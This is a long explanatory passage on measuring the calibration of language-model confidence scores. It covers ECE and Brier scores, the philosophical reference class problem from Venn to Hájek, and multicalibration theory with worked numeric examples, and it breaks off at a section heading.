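# Choosing reference classes for AI uncertainty, and whose errors the choice hides

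## What calibration measures, and why it depends on a grouping

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. A weather service's forecasts are calibrated over a set of days if it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and if the same holds for 10%, 40% and every other figure the service uses. The choice of days matters because the same forecasts could be calibrated over the whole year but badly off in July.

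The same test can be applied to AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores from 11 models of the 2024 and 2025 generations on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but 79% of the answers were right, so the models were overconfident by 9 points on average. A model is underconfident when its average confidence is lower than the percentage of its answers that are right.

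Calibration is a fairly weak property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that gives every answer a score of 0.7 and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, although nobody could use its scores to pick out the wrong answers. Two models can also be equally well calibrated and disagree about a particular case, as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman noted in a 2024 post on a statistics blog.

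Calibration also implies nothing about any single answer. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why we can't obtain an individual probability, meaning the probability for a single case. First, a fixed answer to a fixed question may be either right or wrong, which would make its probability 1 or 0. Second, learning the correct probability for every possible question would generally require observing every possible question. We can observe only a frequency over a set of cases, so somebody has to choose the set. Philosophers call this set a reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

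### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Unlike a weather forecast, a language model's answer usually comes without a percentage. Researchers have several ways of getting one, which *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) sorts into four families.

The oldest method uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each candidate token before producing one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Researchers often adjust this number for length, because long answers otherwise score low. The method treats different wordings separately, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" get separate probabilities even though they are the same answer.

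A simpler method is to ask the model to give a percentage along with its answer. These stated scores are the ones users see, and they are coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%.

Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why answers should be counted by meaning rather than phrasing, as the Paris example shows. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement does not guarantee truth, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes.

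Finally, a separate scorer can estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. The scorer may be a second language model acting as judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that makes its prediction from the numbers inside the first model as it works. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) says that probes take little compute, since they typically need only one run of the model, and that they often perform well on the kind of question they were trained on.

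A model's measured confidence in the same answer can vary a lot with how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used token probabilities to score fixed answers from five open models on four question sets, changing only the text before each answer. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings; with the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify which score was used, how it was read, and which cases it covers.

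### Two ways to put a number on it

Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives the direction of an error, but errors at different confidence levels can offset each other. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess would be within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would show average overconfidence of about 7 points, hiding both the much larger overconfidence at one year and the underconfidence at 20 years.

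Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard repair. Sort the answers into bins by confidence score, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If each margin in the life-expectancy example had its own bin, the ECE would be about 0.18, or 18 points. ECE has several known defects. It depends on where the bin edges fall, bins with few answers push it upward, and it doesn't separate overconfidence from underconfidence because it ignores the sign of each bin's error. The defect that matters most here is that errors within a bin can still offset each other, even though errors in different bins cannot.

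The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It uses no bins, and lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81.

Detommaso and colleagues write the Brier score as the sum of squared calibration error and the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence score. The model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, all of it from the remaining variation. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated.

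### A thousand answers at 80%

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, every one at 80% confidence. Most are to general questions, and 100 concern drug doses.

| Group | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 900 | 80% | 747 (83%) | underconfident by 3 points |
| Drug dosing | 100 | 80% | 53 (53%) | overconfident by 27 points |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 (80%) | none |

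Overall calibration, which pools all the cases, is perfect. ECE is zero because all the answers fall in one bin, and that bin's accuracy matches its stated confidence of 80%. But a pharmacist who asks only about doses gets wrong answers almost half the time, each stated with 80% confidence.

The Brier score would fall only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.152, if the model gave 83% to the general questions and 53% to the dosing ones. A reader cannot tell from the 0.160 alone that a group of dangerous errors accounts for part of it, because a model with accurate confidence in every group could get the same score on harder questions.

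Suppose a developer notices the problem and fixes only the dosing answers, lowering their confidence to 53%. Every user is at least as well off as before. But the general questions are still underconfident by 3 points, and overconfidence on the dosing answers no longer cancels this out, so ECE rises from zero to 0.027. A developer who judged the change by overall ECE would undo it.

Detommaso and colleagues made the same point with US state capitals and citations for theorems in functional analysis, a branch of advanced mathematics. A model could be systematically underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet still be perfectly calibrated overall.

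### Cancellation and dilution

The dosing error disappears because confidence is 27 points too high on 100 answers and 3 points too low on 900, so the two errors cancel. The smaller the group, the smaller the opposite error needed to cancel its error. If a group makes up a fraction $s$ of all cases (its group share) and is overconfident by $g$ points, the remaining cases need to be underconfident by only $sg/(1-s)$ points. For a group with a 1% share and a 50-point error, that is about half a point.

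Real models produce this pattern. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked at answers to computer-security questions that a scorer had given between 70% and 80% confidence. Average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the scorer looked well calibrated. They then split the answers by whether the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers. Only 50.0% were right where it had, compared with 90.6% where it hadn't, although average confidence was almost the same in both groups (75.6% and 76.4%). The scorer had already been corrected topic by topic, so grouping by topic was not enough to reveal the difference. This is one example, picked to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't establish how common such splits are.

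Dilution can hide a group's error even when no opposite error cancels it. Suppose again that a group has a 1% share and a 50-point error, and that everything else is perfectly calibrated. Out of 1,000 answers at 80%, ten belong to the group and three of those are right. In total, 795 answers are right instead of 800, an error of half a point. Chance alone moves the accuracy of 1,000 such answers by more than a point from one sample to the next, so nobody would notice the error. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would eventually show that the half-point error is real, but wouldn't make it any larger.

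A test of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options and writes no text, provides a real example of dilution. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) pooled 279,925 of the model's answers from 22 datasets and found a low ECE of 0.028. Three large datasets supply 63% of those answers. On Emotion, a dataset that tests whether a model can name the feeling in a short text, ECE was 0.279, ten times as high. Emotion's 2,000 answers make up only 0.7% of the pool, so they can add at most 0.002 to the pooled figure. ECE was also higher, at 0.165, on AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, mostly in African languages.

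Cancellation between datasets can't explain much of this, because Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22. The datasets with poor calibration are small, so they have little effect on the pooled number. Noisy labels may explain some of the Emotion result, since that dataset's labels come from hashtags and a model looks overconfident when its correct answers are marked wrong. The median dataset also had an ECE of 0.028, so the pooled number describes the typical dataset well, but not the worst ones.

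### Ways to divide up the queries

In the technical literature, a group is defined by a yes-or-no rule, and one case can belong to many groups at once. For example, a question in Portuguese about a child's dose of paracetamol belongs with medical questions, questions in Portuguese and questions about children.

The obvious way to group a language model's answers is by topic, as in the dosing example, but they can also be grouped by language. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) used English requests to choose a confidence threshold for Jev above which at least 95% of answers would be right. They then applied it to 51 other languages and regional varieties, and it met that target in eight. Grouping by language alone may still be too coarse, since a question translated from English and a question about local mourning customs can both be in Thai. To test the second kind,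 Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, wrote 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups. The best of 21 models answered 68% correctly, and models' confidence tended to stay high on cultural material where they lacked the relevant knowledge.

Grouping by user, usually by sex or race, is the traditional choice for risk scores computed from a table of personal data. This is harder to do for language models because a prompt seldom includes that information. The grouping can also be based on how the model worked, as in the computer-security case, or how far it had got through a task. Lin and colleagues studied agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, and found overconfidence late in a run that did not show up in the average over all the steps.

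Calibration can't be measured without grouping inputs in some way. Even a plain ECE calculation groups them, using only their confidence scores. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that this assumes all inputs with the same score are interchangeable.

There is also no obvious place to stop dividing the questions. Suppose that 80 of the 100 dosing questions concern adults, with 48 answered correctly, and 20 concern children, with 5 answered correctly. The overconfidence of 27 points becomes 20 points for adults and 55 for children. One could keep splitting the questions about children, by weight or by drug, until each group held a single question, which is too few to give a meaningful frequency.

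### Why argument, theorem and measurement answer different questions

Counting more cases won't settle which of those groups should supply the number for one particular child, since each group already has its own valid frequency. That depends on what makes a reference class the right one, and the evidence on this question consists of philosophical argument.

Mathematicians can set aside the question of which groups to use. They take a list of groups as given and study whether one set of confidence scores can be calibrated within every group at once, a property called multicalibration, and how much data that would take. Their theorems hold for any list, including one that leaves out children.

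Only measurement can establish whether an actual model is wrong about children's doses, and by how much. The results depend on the model, the questions, the source of the confidence score, and which groups someone thought to check or a search procedure found.

Hullman became interested in multicalibration after hearing several theorists propose that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could just use a multicalibrated model. She contrasted this with papers on medical risk prediction, one of which described calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as utopian and not worth pursuing. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Multicalibration requires calibration only for the groups on a specified list, and its guarantees assume enough data in each group, which the medical researchers doubted they would ever have.

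## Philosophical arguments about which reference class to use

In the thousand-answer example, the model was right on 80% of all questions, 53% of dosing questions and 25% of dosing questions about children. A parent who asks about a child's dose wants one number, and philosophers have argued about how to pick it since the 1860s, mostly using examples from insurance, medicine and the courts.

### Venn's John Smith

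The English logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Anything has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and inspecting it more closely won't show which class to prefer. One of his examples is John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of that age survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer.

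Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes are nested. Members of a narrower class resemble Smith more closely, so the frequency among them is a better guide to his case. But narrow classes have few members, and frequencies based on a few cases are unstable. Venn would therefore stop narrowing when the loss in numbers outweighed the gain in resemblance, though with unlimited records he would have continued.

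Choosing between classes is harder when they overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Should an Englishman with tuberculosis go? Both figures could be true whether the island killed or cured almost all English people with tuberculosis. Venn said that anyone forced to choose would use the tuberculosis figure, because the man's lungs matter more to his health than his birthplace does. He added that this choice relies on knowledge from outside the statistics.

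He himself thought that probability concerns averages and supports no conclusion about Smith as an individual. An insurer could charge Smith either the English rate or the tuberculosis rate and still break even over many customers, but only while the mix of customers stayed the same. Once English patients noticed that the tuberculosis rate was cheaper, they would all ask for it. The customers still paying the English rate would then die more often than the old table predicted, even though its counts were correct.

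Confidence scores have the same weakness. If dosing questions rose from 10% to 30% of the thousand answers, overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 74% even if the model stayed the same.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, named the reference class problem and gave its best-known rule, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of events, so strictly speaking a single event doesn't have one. But people still have to act on single events, so he treated the frequency in the chosen class as a working bet.

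The rule is often sensible, but it has no cut-off for "reliable". The 25% for children's doses comes from 5 right answers out of 20, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 9% to 49%. The interval for all 100 dosing questions is 43% to 63%. One reader could settle on 25% and another on 53%, and both could say they had followed Reichenbach. Statisticians often compromise by pooling, which moves a small group's figure towards that of a larger one.

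Better statistics for each class wouldn't help when classes overlap. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a story about a rodeo to ask whether a court could hold a spectator liable on statistics alone. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2018) illustrates the problem of overlapping classes with a version in which the statistics conflict. A thousand people attend the rodeo, and only ten of them pay. One attendee, Alfred, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout.

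| Class | Members | Did not pay | Frequency of not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Reichenbach's rule excludes the attendees as a reference class for the probability that Alfred didn't pay, since the Scouts and the Canadians are both narrower classes. It can't choose between those two because neither contains the other, even though there are fewer Canadians. The rule calls for the class of Canadian Scouts, but nobody has a frequency for it. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) attribute the lack of data to Alfred being the only Canadian Scout.

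In Bolinger's example, nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer was both a Scout and a Canadian. If Alfred were the only Canadian Scout, he would have to be one of the people who paid, but Bolinger doesn't say that he is the only one.

Raising the number of payers to 11 restores the puzzle and barely changes the 0.99. The totals now allow only one arrangement in which Alfred didn't pay, with all nine other Scouts and both other Canadians paying and nobody else. They allow 17,784 arrangements in which he did, because eight of the nine other Scouts, one of the two other Canadians and one of the 988 remaining spectators must then have paid too. If every arrangement is equally likely, the probability that Alfred didn't pay is 1 in 17,785, which is far from all three frequencies.

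But the records give no reason to think that the arrangements are equally likely. Perhaps Canadian Scouts like climbing fences.

Reichenbach knew that frequencies in two classes don't determine the frequency in their overlap, so he could only recommend collecting more cases from the overlap. That is good advice for a researcher with time and money, but it doesn't help when there are no more cases to collect, as when Alfred is the only Canadian Scout at the rodeo.

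### Salmon's homogeneous classes

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher who had studied under Reichenbach, proposed looking for a class so uniform that dividing it further would make no difference. A class $A$ is homogeneous for an outcome $B$ if, for every permitted property $C$ found among its members,

$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) = P(B \mid A).$$

He would then use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case, because a narrower one would discard data without any gain. If the Scouts were homogeneous for non-payment, being Canadian would make no difference among them, and Alfred's probability would be 0.1. The Canadians could not also be homogeneous, because Canadian Scouts would then need a frequency of both 0.1 and 0.33. Homogeneity would therefore settle the conflict if anyone could find out which class was homogeneous.

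The word "permitted" is necessary because dividing spectators into those who paid and those who didn't always changes the frequency. Salmon ruled out divisions that use the outcome itself. The restriction was hard to state precisely, and he drew on the mathematician Richard von Mises's work on selecting cases from a sequence without looking at their outcomes.

Homogeneity is a condition on every possible division, and Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can verify it with finite data and computation. There are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ ways to split 100 dosing questions into two groups. One of them separates the 53 questions with right answers from the 47 with wrong answers, and a list of question numbers can describe this split without mentioning the outcome. A test of every split would therefore always find a difference, so the tester has to check only some of them, and passing shows only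 that the tester found no difference in those.

Even one split can be inconclusive. Suppose the 20 questions about children cover two drugs, and the model gets 3 of 10 right for one and 2 of 10 for the other. It might be equally accurate on both, but a true gap of 30 percentage points would also fit these results.

### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

Henry Kyburg, another American philosopher, spent decades on rules that would give an answer even when the classes conflict. He allowed the answer to be a range. In his system, two ranges conflict when neither lies inside the other. The version he published with Choh Man Teng in 2001 has three rules:

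1. When two ranges conflict and only one takes account of known background frequencies, use that one. For example, the share of positive patients who are actually ill beats the test's general accuracy, since it allows for how rare the illness is.
2. When two ranges conflict and one class contains the other, use the narrower class.
3. If several ranges remain, discard any that contains a tighter one. If the rest still conflict, take the shortest range that covers them all.

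For Alfred, the second rule removes the attendees. The frequencies for Scouts and Canadians conflict, so the third rule gives a range from 0.1 to 0.33. Canadian Scouts have a range from 0 to 1, because nobody knows anything about them. That range contains both frequencies, so it doesn't conflict with either. This improves on always preferring the narrowest class, because a class with no data can't displace one with good data.

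The range doesn't bound the frequency among Canadian Scouts, which could be 0 or 1, so it is less cautious than it looks. The figure of 1 in 17,785 also lies outside it. The philosopher Isaac Levi also argued in 1977 that Kyburg's approach can violate conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Kyburg accepted that his rules conflict with conditionalisation and kept them.

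Small samples cause further trouble. If we treat the ten Scouts and three Canadians as samples from larger populations, the 95% confidence intervals for non-payment are 0.003 to 0.445 for Scouts and 0.008 to 0.906 for Canadians. Neither interval lies inside the other, so Kyburg's answer is 0.003 to 0.906, which is nearly useless. If the lower end of the Canadian interval had been 0.002, the Scout interval would have fitted inside it, and the answer would have been 0.003 to 0.445. It's hard to believe that what we should think about Alfred depends on a difference of 0.006.

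### Hájek's argument that every useful theory has the problem

Venn and Reichenbach both defined probability as frequency, and many philosophers took the reference class problem as a reason to define it some other way. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this doesn't work. He went through the main rival theories and found a version of the problem in each:

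- The classical theory, associated with Laplace, divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones. Somebody has to decide what counts as a case. Counting arrangements of payers gives Alfred 1 in 17,785, but counting two possibilities, paid and didn't pay, gives him 1 in 2.
- The logical theory treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim. That degree changes with the evidence included and the language used to describe it.
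- The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. The same coin toss is a toss of a fair coin and a toss with a particular force and spin, and these set-ups can have different tendencies.
- The subjective theory treats probability as a person's degree of belief, or credence. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, the person still needs to know which frequencies to match.

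Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem. A pure subjectivist requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another, so one person could give Alfred 0.99 and another 0.1, and neither would be mistaken. Some propensity theorists say that each single event has its own tendency but say little about how to measure it. Hájek called these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anybody's decisions. He concluded that any theory informative enough to guide belief will have a reference class problem.

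He then split the problem in two. One part asks what Alfred's probability is. Hájek thought this question was badly posed, because probability always relates an event to a condition. Standard textbooks start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them:

$$P(X \mid A) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}, \qquad P(A) > 0.$$

Hájek would start with conditional probability instead. On his view, "the probability that Alfred didn't pay" is incomplete in the same way as "Alfred is taller". The figures 0.99, 0.1 and 0.33 are probabilities given three different conditions, so they don't contradict each other.

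The other part of the problem is which conditional probability a person should use when deciding what to believe or do. Hájek conceded that his proposal leaves this part unsolved. It is the part that matters to a pharmacist, who already knows that the 80% and the 53% describe different sets of questions and still has to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Causes, credences and model selection

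One reply is to choose the class by what causes the outcome, as Venn did when he preferred to classify the patient by his lungs rather than his birthplace. *The propensity theory* (*Synthese*, 2007) restates that theory using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causation and presents the result as a solution to the reference class problem.

Bolinger also mentions causal relevance as a usual reason for preferring one class to another. Doctors judge a growth by its size and shape, not by the day it was found, because they know something about what causes cancer. This is probably the best reason for preferring a class, but it requires causal knowledge. The rodeo records contain none, and nobody has a complete list of what makes a language model get a dose wrong.

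Another reply comes from the philosophy of medicine, where Fuller had raised a problem about probability judgments for individual patients. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) accepts the problem but denies that interpreting the probabilities as credences instead of propensities would solve it. A doctor would still need to know which objective facts should constrain the credence, so the reply supports Hájek's argument more than it answers it.

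The legal scholar Edward Cheng made a more practical proposal in 2009. He suggested comparing reference classes with the methods that statisticians use to choose between models. One of these is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of frequencies the model estimates, $L$ is the probability it gives to the observed results, and lower scores are better. A single frequency for all 100 dosing questions gives an AIC of 140.3. Using separate frequencies for adults (48 of 80 right) and children (5 of 20) lowers it to 134.2. Splitting the children's questions again by drug, with 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 right, raises it to 135.9. By this criterion, the questions should therefore be divided by age only.

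This gives Venn's trade-off between resemblance and numbers a definite stopping point, which is the same for any two people using the same data and candidate divisions. But AIC compares only the divisions someone has proposed, so a developer who never recorded patients' ages would miss the better division by age. It also can't score a class with no data, so it doesn't help in Alfred's case. And it gives every answer equal weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong state capital.

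### When a frequency is enough to act on

Choosing a class doesn't settle whether its frequency is good enough to act on. Bolinger separates three steps that people tend to treat as one: finding a high frequency in a class, becoming highly confident about a member of that class, and treating the matter as settled. The rodeo example is about moving from frequency to confidence, but most of her article is about moving from confidence to treating the matter as settled.

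In one of her cases, a bus injures a man in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong for a court to hold the company liable on that figure alone. Yet it seems acceptable to rule against Blue on the testimony of a witness who is right 80% of the time, even if Blue owns only half the buses and the probability that it was responsible is therefore lower. Someone reading old court cases at bedtime may conclude from the 90% figure that Blue was responsible, because nothing happens if the reader is wrong, whereas a judge with the same evidence could wrong somebody by acting on it.

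Bolinger argues that when a mistake would be serious, a person needs evidence that can rule out that particular error. Raising the threshold for serious cases would not be enough, because a general statistic often can't rule out the error, however high it is. Her view would explain why a pharmacist might want to check a dose even when a model's 95% confidence was calibrated for dosing questions.

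A badly chosen class can harm the person put into it. Bolinger discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the black men in the club were attendants, so the frequency of attendants in the class she used was high. But the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, and Roth and Tolbert point out that a class based on clothing would have been more appropriate.

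### From groups to individuals, and back

The rules so far are all meant to derive a probability for an individual from frequencies in groups. In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid contrasted this with reasoning from individuals to groups. One starts by giving each case its own probability, without saying where it came from, and then works out what these probabilities imply for groups. In any large group, the average of the individual probabilities should be close to the observed frequency.

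Individual probabilities can be tested on several reference classes without first choosing a single correct one. A score of 80% on each of the 20 questions about children's doses implies about 16 right answers, but the model got 5. If the scores were correct and the answers independent, a result that bad would occur less than once in 5 million tries. The model's scores pass when tested on all 1,000 questions together, but anyone who also tests them on these 20 will reject them.

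However, passing the tests doesn't make the individual numbers right. Giving each of the children's questions a score of 0.25 matches the group's frequency, but so does giving 1 to the five questions with right answers and 0 to the other fifteen. With 11 payers at the rodeo, one could give Alfred any probability of non-payment from 0 to 1 and adjust everyone else's to match the frequencies among attendees, Scouts and Canadians exactly. Checking more groups would narrow the choice, but only if there were data on those groups.

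Dawid showed in 1985 that if two forecasters predict the same infinite sequence of events, and each is calibrated on every subsequence that a computable rule could pick out in advance, their forecasts must eventually agree. This comes close to giving single events objective probabilities, but it requires an infinite sequence and infinitely many calibration tests. With finite data, two forecasters can pass every test anyone has run and still disagree about Alfred.

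### What argument leaves open

These arguments establish that a probability without a stated class is incomplete, and that larger samples of the same classes won't show which class to use. They also undermine a common reading of risk scores. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that calibration within a group doesn't determine what a score means for a member of that group, because that person also belongs to many other groups.

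Philosophical arguments can't establish how far apart the frequencies in different reference classes are. The frequencies always differ in principle, but a difference of half a percentage point would rarely matter to a patient, while one of 50 points might be fatal. Venn observed that insurers could usually rely on the figures for men of the same age in the country as a whole, because a man's home and occupation seldom changed them much. Tuberculosis and a few dangerous trades changed them a great deal. Insurers learned from records of deaths which differences mattered. Similarly, Fedorova and colleagues had to count right and wrong answers to find the split in the computer-security questions that average confidence had hidden.

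## Theorems on multicalibration: calibration in many groups at once

Philosophers looked for the right reference class for a given case. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, the computer scientists Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) asked instead whether one set of scores could be calibrated within every class on a long list. They were concerned about discrimination by algorithms.

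One of their examples is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. Suppose 30% of people in a poor community would repay. The bank has little to gain from studying the community closely, so its software gives everyone there a score of 0.3. The scores are calibrated for that community, but the bank turns away every applicant from it who would have repaid, including those whose records made them easy to identify.

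### Two definitions

Let $x$ be a case, such as a question together with a model's answer. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $f(x)$ is the confidence score. The list of groups is $\mathcal{C}$, $S$ is any group on it, and $\alpha$ is the permitted error, such as 0.05. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the cases that meet the condition after the vertical bar.

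Multiaccuracy requires the average score to match the average outcome in every group on the list:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,f(x)-y \mid x\in S\,]\,\right|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C}.$$

The term "multiaccuracy" comes from *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018). Multiaccuracy is a weak requirement because errors within a group can still cancel. If every answer in a group has a 50% chance of being right, a model can score half of them 1 and the other half 0 and still pass.

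Multicalibration also requires the scores to be right at each confidence level:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x)=v,\ x\in S\,]-v\,\right|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C}\text{ and every score } v.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, between 75% and 85% of the medical answers with a score of 0.8 must be right, and the same margin applies to every other group and score. Below, "slice" means the answers in one group that share a score.

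The formal definition in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* differs in two ways. It exempts up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some slices contain too few answers to give a meaningful frequency. It also compares scores with individual probabilities instead of outcomes. Nobody needs to know those probabilities, since their average over a large slice will be close to the observed frequency if the outcomes are roughly independent.

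Calibrated multiaccuracy is an intermediate condition that combines multiaccuracy with overall calibration. It can still miss errors at particular scores within a group. Suppose a model answers 200 law questions and 200 history questions, and gives half of each set a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. In law, 50% of the answers at 0.6 are right and 90% of those at 0.8. In history, 70% are right at both scores. Pooling the subjects gives 60% and 80%, so overall calibration is perfect. The average score in each subject is 0.7, which matches its accuracy, so the model is also multiaccurate. It meets both conditions even though its scores are off by 10 points in every combination of subject and score.

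Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, argue that multiaccuracy plus global calibration is often a good compromise. It takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone, developers can build it from standard software, and it is enough for some theoretical results previously derived from full multicalibration. But a reader who wants to know what 0.8 means on a law question needs full multicalibration.

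### Groups that a rule can pick out

The list can't contain every possible group. One such group is the set of all wrong answers, and calibration within it would require giving each answer a score of zero. Calibration in every group would therefore require predicting every outcome perfectly, which nobody can learn to do from a small sample. Salmon faced the same problem when he had to rule out dividing the spectators by whether they had paid.

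Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the list to computationally identifiable groups, meaning those that some rule from a chosen class can pick out using only the information available about each case. The class might contain all combinations of up to four attributes, such as "in Spanish, about medicine, about a child, and mentions a body weight", or all decision trees up to a certain depth. A richer class of rules gives a stronger guarantee.

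They justify the limit with a story about an auditor. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor finds a set of people who did much better than their scores implied. The developer may have been lazy and overlooked their potential, or these people may just have been lucky. The developer is at fault if a simple rule could have picked them out beforehand, but not if only the outcomes distinguish them.

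This restriction is more workable than Salmon's because anyone can check whether a rule belongs to the class. But someone still has to decide which class to use, and a rule can only use recorded attributes.

Adding more groups doesn't necessarily make the test harder. In *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) point out that a model could give every case the same average score and still be approximately multicalibrated on a very large number of randomly chosen groups. Random groups all have about the same accuracy, so checking them reveals nothing. The useful groups have a different accuracy from other cases with the same score.

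### Four hundred answers at 70%

Suppose a model gives 400 answers, each at 70% confidence, with 100 answers for each combination of two languages and two topics.

| | General | Medical | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 of 100 right | 50 of 100 right | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Spanish | 50 of 100 right | 90 of 100 right | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Both languages | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

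The score is off by 20 points for every combination of language and subject, and half the answers to medical questions in English are wrong. But an auditor who checks English, Spanish, general and medical answers separately will find perfect calibration in all four groups.

The example is artificial, and real errors seldom cancel so neatly, but it shows that a model can be calibrated for each language and each topic without being calibrated for each combination of the two. Likewise, an audit that checks race and sex separately can miss miscalibration in groups defined by both.

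### Correcting one slice at a time

The algorithm for achieving multicalibration is simple. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues use, it starts from a model's existing scores and has four steps:

1. Round all the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For every group on the list and every score on the grid, compare the score with the percentage of answers that were right.
3. Stop if the errors in every group are within the permitted limit.
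4. Otherwise, find the slice with the largest error, counting both its size and how far off it is. Shift its scores to the observed frequency, round again, and return to step 2.

The original version starts everyone at a score of 0.5 and corrects any slice that is outside the limit. Both versions produce the starting model plus a list of patches, such as "if the question is general, in English, and currently scored 0.7, add 0.2". A new answer goes through the patches in order.

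With only the four single-attribute groups on the list, the algorithm stops immediately and leaves all 400 scores at 0.7. If a fifth group is added, general questions in English, the algorithm raises the scores in that group to 0.9 because 90% of those answers are right.

That correction leaves some previously calibrated groups miscalibrated. The only English answers still at 0.7 are the medical ones, of which 50% are right, so the English group is no longer calibrated. The algorithm lowers those scores to 0.5. The only general answers still at 0.7 are the Spanish ones, also 50% right, so it lowers those to 0.5 too. It then raises the Spanish medical answers to 0.9. Adding one group to the list was enough to correct all four combinations.

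As in the dosing example, overall ECE would have been a poor measure of progress. It starts at zero, rises to 0.05 after the first correction, returns to zero after the second, rises to 0.05 again after the third and ends at zero. The Brier score falls at every step, from 0.21 to 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17.

### Why the corrections come to an end

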